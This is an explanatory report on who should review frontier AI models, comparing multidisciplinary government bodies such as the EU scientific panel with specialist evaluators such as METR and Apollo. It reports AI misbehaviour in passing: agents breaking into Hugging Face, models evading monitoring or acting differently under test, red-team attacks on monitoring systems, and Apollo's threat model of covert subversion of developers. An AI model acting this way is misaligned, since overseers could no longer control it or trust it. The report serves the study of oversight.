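# Who should review frontier AI: government reviewers from many disciplines or specialist safety evaluators

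## What is a review of a frontier AI model, and who carries it out now?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. In late 2026, these include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models. The abilities that make such models useful to programmers and biologists can also help someone break into computer systems or work with dangerous viruses. Governments and AI companies are now deciding who should examine the models before and after release. Some proposals give the task to public bodies whose reviewers come from law, economics, security and social science as well as computer science. Others give it to organisations that specialise in testing AI.

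A law or regulation needs a more precise threshold than "near the highest level". Lawmakers have usually based it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) lists thresholds of 10²⁶ operations in an earlier US federal rule and in the Californian bill SB 1047, and 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. Training compute is convenient because developers know it before training starts, but it is a weak guide to danger, because better algorithms achieve more with less compute and further training can add abilities without crossing the threshold.

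### Evaluation, audit and review

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, researchers usually put a series of questions or scenarios to the model and analyse its responses. A system card is the report that a company publishes alongside a new model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a typical test. Virologists wrote its 322 questions about laboratory experiments that had gone wrong, and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, supplied it. Astra scored 55.8%, while 36 human virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold for concern at 31%, a score that only about one expert in five exceeds.

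An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a standard, using information that is not public. It examines the company more than the model. For instance, an auditor might check whether the software that monitors a model for misbehaviour covers all the traffic the company says it does, which can't be determined by asking the model virology questions.

Review is the widest of these terms. It covers evaluating a model, interpreting the results, and making a recommendation or decision. Interpretation is a separate stage because a raw score can mislead. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built from 41 known flaws in a widely used web-browser component, but OpenAI warned that the score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw the testers had supplied, then succeeded using a different published flaw it recalled, so memory may account for part of the result.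 OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### One model from internal testing to release

Astra's review began inside OpenAI. Before staff could use the model widely as a coding agent, it had to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as the people it works for intend, and go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI encrypted the stored copies of the model. It also used software to monitor every run in which the model could use tools and to alert staff who could stop the work.

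Outside testers also received access before release. SecureBio tested Astra's biological abilities, partly on a version from which OpenAI had removed the usual refusals. Irregular, a security company, took part in the hacking tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models and studies their effects, examined how far people can follow and monitor the model's reasoning. The testers had limited time. NPR reported that SecureBio had agreed on five business days and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. UK AISI did not finish its tests of Astra working as an agent, which means carrying out long tasks on its own.

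OpenAI then compared the evidence with the Preparedness Framework, its own rulebook for severe risks. It rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means the model, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It rated Astra "High" for biology and chemistry, and below "High" for the ability to speed up AI research.

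OpenAI then released the model on September 3, 2026, with strengthened safeguards. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT‑6 Astra*, a limited number of organisations got the model first and paying users were to get it within days. Review continued after the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour in all external use where the model works with tools. The company also kept revising the system card. On September 9 it added warnings that an absence of observed failures proves little, and on September 22 it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test.

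### Measuring, judging and deciding

This sequence contains three tasks that people often treat as one when they debate who should review models. Measuring means finding out what a model does in tests. Judging means saying whether the resulting risk is acceptable. Deciding means choosing between a full release, a limited release, a delay and no release.

Outside testers measured Astra's abilities, and OpenAI judged that the model was fit for release under its safeguards. UK AISI, one of the testers, reported abilities that could help the model to evade monitoring, but expressly made no claim about whether monitoring of the model works overall. Testing and judgement were also divided in this way for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, produced findings consistent with the view that the model adds little risk through automated AI research,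 but Anthropic called the risk "low". In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. A change of that kind requires someone to judge what the incidents mean, because it cannot be read off a test score.

A judgement about a model's capabilities also does not determine whether the company releases it. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability and released it with extra protections. When Anthropic found a large increase in the capabilities of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, it held the model back from general release and gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive security work.

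Measuring a model already involves some judgment, both in how to count its answers and in where to set the pass mark. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge and a warning mark of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, cautiously assuming that the model had the knowledge, the score rose to 90%. For the most dangerous biological abilities, OpenAI had no obvious human benchmark, and it set provisional marks for three new tests partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

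### Public or private, one field or many

The question of who should review frontier models involves two choices. The reviewer can be a government body or a private one, and its staff can come mainly from AI testing and security or from several fields, including law, economics and social science. Most of the argument pairs "public" with "many fields" and "private" with "specialist", but these don't have to go together. For example, a government office can hire only machine-learning engineers and security researchers, and a private auditor can employ lawyers and economists.

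The US already has a specialist government office, CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department. The table compares it with the nearest real examples of the other combinations.

| | Staff mainly from AI testing and security | Staff from several fields |
|---|---|---|
| Public | CAISSI in the US; UK AISI in Britain | No full example. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has leaders of mixed backgrounds but does not test models |
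| Private | METR; SecureBio; Irregular | Nearest example: the consulting firm Accenture, with evaluators inside Anthropic |

The right-hand column contains little. The Super Intelligence Force takes its name from the term that President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition agency, would head it. A defence undersecretary is among the vice chairs. This is a broader mix than any testing laboratory has, but the group's work is coordination. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the group adopted its charter on October 15, opening a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology.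 It agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, and one of its vice chairs is to build a system for companies to report incidents.

Accenture is also an imperfect fit. Its evaluators have much the same access at Anthropic as employees, an arrangement the company announced in mid-September. The firm advises on far more than software, but its team at Anthropic is not necessarily multidisciplinary. UK AISI does not fit neatly in the left-hand column, since it studies the effects of AI as well as testing models.

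The arguments on either side are easier to follow if the choice between government and private reviewers is kept separate from the choice of which disciplines they come from. The worry that a reviewer depends on AI companies for its income applies to private reviewers, whatever degrees their staff hold. If a ministry hired the same narrow group of people, there would still be reason to worry that its testers could not weigh economic or legal harm.

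### The US arrangements in early December 2026

No US federal law requires an outside review before a company releases a frontier model. Current reviews are voluntary and based on an executive order from June and an accord from September.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a review procedure. Under this procedure, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials, based on classified tests of the model's hacking abilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under terms that protect confidentiality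 and intellectual property. The developer and the government also choose together which trusted partners get the model early, to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order come before release "to other trusted partners", not before public release as commentators often describe, so the public launch may be later still. The designation depends only on hacking ability, so a model with worrying skill in biology but ordinary skill in hacking would fall outside it. The Commerce Department, where CAISSI sits, has only a consulting role in designing the procedure. The order also rules out reading these provisions as creating a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

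Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and that it would probably mirror evaluations already under way. The White House has kept the document secret. De Mooy pointed out that after the first weeks of practice, nobody outside could tell when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension or what happens when the time runs out. Although the framework is called voluntary, the government used a separate legal power, an export-control order, to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days that same summer. Testing in Britain also depends on the companies' consent, and Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

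The accord dates from September 29, 2026. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later White House statements. Executives of Microsoft and other companies attended the meeting and did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the four layers of control that the signatories accepted:

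- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls from outside
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them

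Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord contains no penalties, names no auditors, sets no detailed standards for their tests and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Arnold & Porter's lawyers think a company that breaks its public promise could still face a claim for deceptive practices or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, for misleading investors.

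The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when members of the task force met the six companies. CNA, the Singapore broadcaster, reported the terms from the White House statement. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce a process for implementing the technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, a softer commitment than the one to hire an auditor.

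The December date covers only the hiring of auditors. As Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The order of the dates is also awkward, because an audit needs a standard to check against, and the companies can hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards have to exist.

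## What would a government review by many disciplines look like?

No country yet has a full example of a public body where lawyers, economists and social scientists test frontier models alongside engineers. The case for creating one rests on arguments about what a review has to find out and on a few partial examples, the most developed of which is the European Union's panel of scientific advisers. Advocates include philosophers, lawyers and civil-rights specialists. They generally accept that someone has to test models for dangerous abilities, but they think such tests only partly establish whether a model is safe to release.

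### Why harm depends on more than the model

If a test shows that a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the damage depends on who can use the model and whether attackers already had a cheaper way to do the same thing. It also depends on how quickly software makers fix the flaws, whether hospitals and banks install the fixes, and whether the law gives any of them a reason to hurry. Reviewers can't answer these questions by running the model again. They need people who know how criminals choose targets, how firms decide what to spend on security, and who pays when a break-in succeeds.

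Some evaluators accept this. Conrad Stosz, who heads governance at the research non-profit Transluce and chairs an industry group for evaluators, told NPR that it matters what a model is used for and who gets access to it, as well as how powerful it is. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview fits the same reasoning, since giving only a limited group of partners access meant that far fewer people could misuse the model, even though its abilities were unchanged.

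A model with unremarkable scores for dangerous abilities can still do harm in the wrong setting. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) points out that AI models now shape high-stakes decisions in business and government, while the people who assess them often rely on fixed question sets, internal demonstrations and short trials. These methods show little about how a model performs in real use, how its effects differ between groups, or what its later consequences are. The paper calls for evaluation that continues over time and is grounded in law as well as engineering.

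*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which developers report test results, incidents and safeguards to the government. The officials who receive a report can consult specialists in national security or public health, ask the developer for more information, request or run further tests, and recommend changes to the rules. Experts from universities and civil society see the information on risks and safeguards, and advise both the government and the developers. The officials must be able to keep secrets, understand the technology, act on what they learn and stay independent. Kolt and colleagues expected governments to need significant time and talent to build the necessary social and technical capacity.

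A wider review is also less certain, because engineers can repeat a hacking test and compare the scores but cannot repeat an AI system's effects on the labour market. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington, favours broad assessment, but its overview *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system. The overview also notes that there is little agreement about the main risks or how they might arise.

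The best reply is that a narrow review depends on similar predictions but leaves them unexamined. Any pass mark on a biology test, including OpenAI's provisional marks for Astra, depends on assumptions about who will use the model, what they already know and what else they would need to cause harm. Adding reviewers who study attackers or public health would not remove the guesswork, but they would be qualified to challenge those assumptions.

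### From a 2023 article to official bodies

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made an early case for this position on advanced AI in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). At the time, large AI companies were funding safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products, and the British government had just committed £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce. Research priorities were still being settled. Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not address critical questions, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI.

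The key term in this literature is "sociotechnical", which Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as placing the risks of a technical system within the larger social systems to which it belongs. For instance, a sociotechnical evaluation of a medical chatbot would look at the accuracy of its answers, but also at the doctors who rely on it and the patients who can't get an appointment.

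Lazar and Nelson were writing about research, but later writers have supplied part of the case for applying their argument to official reviewers. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* cites their article and tries to reconcile groups whose differing priorities had led to conflict. It identifies a large overlap in the outcomes these groups want from AI, and proposes research on how people and AI systems interact. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that if AI safety means preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, then bias, misinformation and privacy belong to it as fully as the topics that usually get the attention, and people should judge each effort on its merits. On that view, an office that tests only for hacking and biological weapons covers only part of AI safety.

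Governments have followed this advice unevenly. The British taskforce grew into UK AISI, which studies the effects of AI on society. But when the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US Commerce Department's testing office has concentrated on national security. The EU went further towards the sociotechnical view by including fundamental rights and equality in its rules for choosing scientific advisers.

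### What a test for cyber and biological danger leaves out

The second argument for reviewers from many disciplines is that a model falling outside the June executive order's hacking test could still reveal personal information, treat job applicants differently by race, or put many people out of work.

CDT made the case for broader assessment in September 2026 with *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, guidelines for policymakers by Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva. Bogen had earlier led responsible-AI strategy at Meta and co-written research on how Facebook's ad delivery could produce biased outcomes. The three warn that a badly designed outside assessment system could miss the most important ways risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. One of their examples is a 2021 New York City law that requires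 audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change much about how employers behave.

Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the guidelines call for skills covering privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, biased outputs and physical safety. Of these, only cybersecurity is relevant to the test in the executive order. Mental health is perhaps the clearest example of what a narrow review would miss. A model may encourage a distressed user's delusions without any dangerous technical ability, and a psychiatrist is more likely than a security engineer to recognise the pattern. The guidelines also recommend that audits examine incentives inside the company. This requires people who understand how organisations work, since a model's test results can't show whether managers reward staff for reporting problems.

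The choice of reviewers can therefore affect which harms receive attention. At a National Academies workshop, Bogen said that choices about measurement shape what counts as a risk and how severe people think it is. If an office measures only hacking, it will produce little evidence about discrimination, and officials may mistake the missing evidence for an absence of harm. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports CDT's similar concern that the industry's own proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties.

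This evidence supports a mix of disciplines better than it supports review by government. CDT was writing about third parties in general, including private ones, and its skills list could apply equally to an auditing firm or a ministry. O'Shaughnessy also thinks that companies assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to win support inside the company for deeper changes. But Bogen has said that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools. Governments, unlike private testers, can supply some of those tools, such as fines or orders to withdraw a product.

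Timing is another difficulty. SecureBio had four days to test Astra's biological abilities. In that time, a reviewer could compare a model's answers about job applicants of different races, or check whether it reproduces private information from its training data. But no reviewer could measure the model's effect on employment, which does not exist until companies start using the model. A broad review would have to keep collecting evidence after release, as Ho and colleagues recommend, and treat any early finding about jobs as a forecast.

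### The objection to review by intelligence agencies

A government review of AI models can still be narrow. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a review overseen by the NSA, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence. Hatheway objected within days in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). The public now depends on the discretion of a few company executives, and Hatheway argued that a federal review would be no better if intelligence officials staffed it and the industry influenced it directly. A review under the reported option also would not necessarily stop a release, and a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

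Hatheway argues that an independent research capacity should extend beyond the intelligence agencies so that it can examine the full range of public concerns, including data privacy and the integrity of information. The executive order that followed in June strengthened this argument, because it left the director of the NSA to decide which models count as covered.

A practical reason to involve intelligence agencies is that they know things about attackers that nobody else does, such as whether a foreign military already has a particular hacking technique. The objection to involving them is strongest when they run the review alone, and weaker when they advise a civilian body.

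As an alternative, Hatheway imagines a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computing resources and stable funding from government and philanthropy. The institutes would test models before and after release and publish the results. This would bring more fields into the review, but the reviewers would work outside government.

### How the EU's scientific panel works

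The EU has come closest to recruiting official reviewers from many fields. Its AI Act puts the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of enforcing the rules for general-purpose models and provides for a scientific panel to advise it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules and limits it to 60 members.

The Commission recruited all 60 members through an open call that closed on September 14, 2025. It announced their appointment on June 1, 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Candidates needed a doctorate in a relevant area or equivalent experience, as well as a record of research on AI or its effects. They could not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one. They had to declare jobs, consultancies, research funding and other interests from the previous five years, and the Commission publishes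 the declarations of those it selects. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) lists eight fields, and each candidate had to show expertise in at least one:

- evaluation of models' abilities, tendencies and effects, with fundamental-rights assessments and economic impact analysis among the examples
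- methods for assessing risk
- safeguards and risk management, including internal audits and responses to incidents
- risks from misuse and deployment, which range from chemical and biological weapons to manipulation, discrimination and public health
- the use of AI for hacking
- AI companies' protection of their own models and data
- risks that emerge from a model's own behaviour, such as deception or escape from human control
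- measurement of the computing power used in training

The call mentions economics and law mainly as examples within broader fields, and it reserves no seat for an economist or a lawyer. The regulation provides for "multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary" expertise, but it includes fundamental rights and equality only "as appropriate". Its nationality rules are much firmer. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and each of these countries should have between one and three members if suitable candidates apply. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the under-represented gender.

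The EU's scientific panel on AI is mixed, with a technical majority. The European Commission's page *AI Scientific Panel* describes the members as "leading technical experts", most of whom work in academia. Members include the legal scholars Michèle Finck and Céline Castets-Renard, the economist Jakub Growiec and the philosopher Judith Simon. The panel also overlaps with the field of specialist evaluation, since it includes Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who each helped to found a specialist organisation that tests AI models.

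The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office that a general-purpose model may pose a risk across the EU. An alert goes through these stages:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert. They can do this on their own initiative, without waiting for a request from the AI Office.
2. They gather evidence. If at least three members ask for it, the chair may have the panel's secretariat organise a hearing with outside parties. Its conclusions must be public.
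3. They can seek confidential information from the model's developer. The member leading the task, called the rapporteur, needs the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members if all the seats are filled. The AI Office then weighs the need for the information against the protection of trade secrets. If it agrees, the Commission sends the request, and only the rapporteur and the members working on the task see the answer.
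4. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, which means 31 votes on a full panel. The panel sends the alert and its evidence to the AI Office through a secure channel.
5. The AI Office decides whether to act. It has two weeks to do so, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

The panel cannot stop a release or compel a developer to give access to its files. The Commission makes those decisions, and it gained the power to demand access to frontier models on August 2, 2026. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), little more than half the size of the panel that advises it. The Commission can appoint individual panel members to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It must first check whether the appointment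 would compromise their other work for the panel and, if so, excuse them from that work.

The pay rules may limit how much work the panel does on its own initiative. The Commission pays members who lead or contribute to a task the AI Office has requested, and covers travel for the rest. Alerts that members prepare unprompted therefore appear to be unpaid, yet the panel's independence depends on its freedom to raise concerns that the AI Office has not thought of or would prefer to leave alone.

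The panel's early work has been largely technical. On October 9, 2026, it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, the ability of humans to monitor models, and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. It first met in person on November 23, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The October topics were reasonable after a summer of incidents, but they reveal little about what the panel's lawyers and economists will contribute.

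The EU also separates experts from representatives of interested groups, who sit on an Advisory Forum. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that the forum's members come from universities, civil society and industry, including small companies. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent roles on it. A trade association or a rights group can argue its case in the forum, while members of the scientific panel must act in a personal capacity. This helps protect the panel's independence, but it leaves the official body that knows most about fundamental rights off the panel, which can issue alerts.

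### American plans for government reviewers

Several American proposals would give the government much more power over a release than the EU panel has, but they contain less detail on the mix of disciplines.

In August 2026, Third Way, a centre-left think tank, published one of these proposals, *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026). Sexton argues that developers should have to submit every frontier model for vetting before release, and that the public should not get a model that fails. The reviewer would answer one question: "Is this model safe to release?" Defenders of critical infrastructure would get a model first. A decision to block or release a model would have a time limit, and the reviewer could reverse the decision if circumstances changed. Evaluation would continue after release.

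Sexton's main example is the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June. The government issued its export-control order after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the order without explaining what had made the model safe. Sexton argues that such decisions look political even if they aren't, and that a fixed legal process would treat companies more equally.

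The memo offers two ways to organise the vetting. In one, the Commerce Department's testing office, then called CAISI, would decide directly and would have easier access to classified information. In the other, the government would license private verifiers, as in the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress. Sexton admits that the first option has drawbacks. Government agencies can take years to act, while companies release new models every few months, and a White House that controlled CAISI could use it for purposes other than safety.

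Under either option, Sexton wants Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. The memo calls for experts instead of political appointees, but it doesn't require a mix of disciplines or specify which professions CAISI should hire. It does require consultation with the intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies that hold relevant classified information. Its "holistic" evaluation centres on catastrophic harm, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. CAISI could therefore follow the plan while spending all the new money on engineers and biologists.

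*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes two proposals in Congress that would also have government officials review AI models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably watch a model develop over months. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Neither is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

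The evaluators in both cases would answer to the government, but these powers alone do not determine who they would be. A regulator with the power to refuse approval could employ only security engineers, or it could add economists and civil-rights lawyers. The same is true of a team inside a company, although its location would probably favour people who can read code and follow a training run. Under either plan, the mix of disciplines would depend on the regulator's hiring rules and the harms it had to consider.

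### Many agencies or many disciplines

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October, looks at first like a review body with broad membership. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leading members as Clayton, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

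The White House has not announced any power for the group to test, approve or block models. The group's leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate late reports of incidents, but Stan reported that the group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. The risk report that the group commissioned from the president's science advisers will have three headings: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and the control and accountability of models. Employment, privacy and discrimination are not among them, even though the FTC, whose chairman is one of the group's leaders, handles privacy cases.

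The group also shows the difference between a mix of agencies and a mix of disciplines. Its four leaders come from different parts of the government, and all have law degrees, though Michael and Kupor made their careers in technology companies and venture capital. An agency mainly contributes its powers and information. For example, the FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and the intelligence agencies can read classified reports. A discipline contributes a method, such as an economist's way of estimating how many jobs a new tool displaces or a psychologist's way of measuring whether a chatbot makes its users more isolated.

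A review that involves several agencies doesn't necessarily draw on several disciplines. The June executive order had three agencies design its review procedure, but that procedure is based only on models' hacking ability. The EU's panel mainly advises a single office, but its members include lawyers, an economist and a philosopher.

Kolt and colleagues suggested that different government bodies might be best placed to receive different information, with findings about hacking going to a cybersecurity agency and those about biology to a biosecurity agency. Each report would then reach people who understand it, but this could leave no one responsible for harms that fall between agencies or for weighing one harm against another. Adding a dozen labour economists and civil-rights lawyers to the Commerce Department's testing office would widen its reviews more than adding another security agency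 would.

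## What would a review by specialist safety evaluators look like?

A panel of lawyers, economists and scientists can weigh only the evidence that someone has already obtained from the model and its developer. Supporters of specialist review think that obtaining this evidence is harder than it looks and that few people can do it well. They would give the job to organisations that mainly test AI models or audit safety practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this arrangement. It proposes that private auditors do most of the examining while governments set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones.

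### Why testing needs specialists

Part of the skill is knowing when a result is misleading. OpenAI had to allow for refusals in one of Astra's biology scores and for possible memorisation in a hacking score, and a reviewer who had never run such tests could easily have missed both problems. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that the problem gets worse when testers evaluate groups of agents working together rather than single models, because many more things can affect the result. Reuel also thinks nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. That is a reason to prefer testers who know their methods' weaknesses, but it also limits how much anyone should rely on their verdicts.

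The tests also go out of date quickly. METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5.1, at first mainly studied what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to whole research projects. It has since begun to study whether agents might do things that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. On its website, METR used to list finding new security flaws among the abilities it expected AI to gain eventually. It has removed the item because AI systems can now do it.

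New abilities have led to new kinds of test. METR's *Updates* page describes an exercise, published in March 2026, in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI.

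Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, or saved version, of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is no longer enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo's main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught it.

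Third, Brundage and colleagues think most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough experts, and to adapt when models change. Private groups can pay more, and METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs. They can also raise money quickly. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The US Commerce Department's testing office has a budget of $15 million a year.

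This argument is weaker than the other two. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Kevin Werbach of the Wharton business school told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now". Some governments have also built technical teams. Brundage and colleagues themselves credit UK AISI and its American counterpart with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. They therefore also argue that relying on government would concentrate power. Governments already regulate AI and use it for national security, and if they did all the auditing as well, one institution would control most of the oversight.

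### METR, Apollo Research and Transluce

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as a project at the Alignment Research Center and became a separate non-profit in 2023. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. Donations pay for most of its work, and its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI. It also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies, or from donors acting for employees of frontier companies, but it uses free access to the companies' models. It publishes summaries of its pre-release tests of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and reviews of the risk reports that Anthropic writes about itself.

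Apollo Research looks more narrowly for "scheming", which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as a model covertly subverting its developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is a member of the EU's scientific panel. Apollo also publishes policy work on how companies should govern the models they use internally, and offers a software product called Watcher.

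The research non-profit Transluce is currently working at OpenAI to assess the company's alignment tests. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training. The tests need review because, if they have gaps, a model can pass all of them and still be unsafe. Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

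### A specialist evaluation from contract to report

Apollo's current assessment of OpenAI is a useful example because both parties have published many of its terms. Six people from Apollo are to work inside OpenAI for four months under an agreement announced on November 16, 2026.

The work starts with an access agreement. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, along with training data, earlier test results and records of changes to the training. Apollo can also examine the monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged, and will get computing power for its own tests. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information by citing technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees the assessors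 may speak to.

Evaluators have to protect what they learn. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

The next step is a threat model, an account of what could go wrong and how. In Apollo's, a model might secretly work against OpenAI without the company's safeguards detecting it. METR (2026) organised a broader assessment of four companies around means, motive and opportunity. Means covers the harmful actions agents could take, motive covers why they might try, and opportunity depends on conditions inside the company, including how closely the agents are monitored.

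Apollo then turns the threat into claims that evidence could support or contradict. It will assess four:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about subversion, people could detect that reasoning.

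Each claim calls for different evidence: training records for the first, new experiments for the second, and logs of internal use for the third. The claims are also easier to disprove than to prove. One clear transcript of a model sabotaging its monitor would refute the third claim, but a search that finds no sabotage might have missed it.

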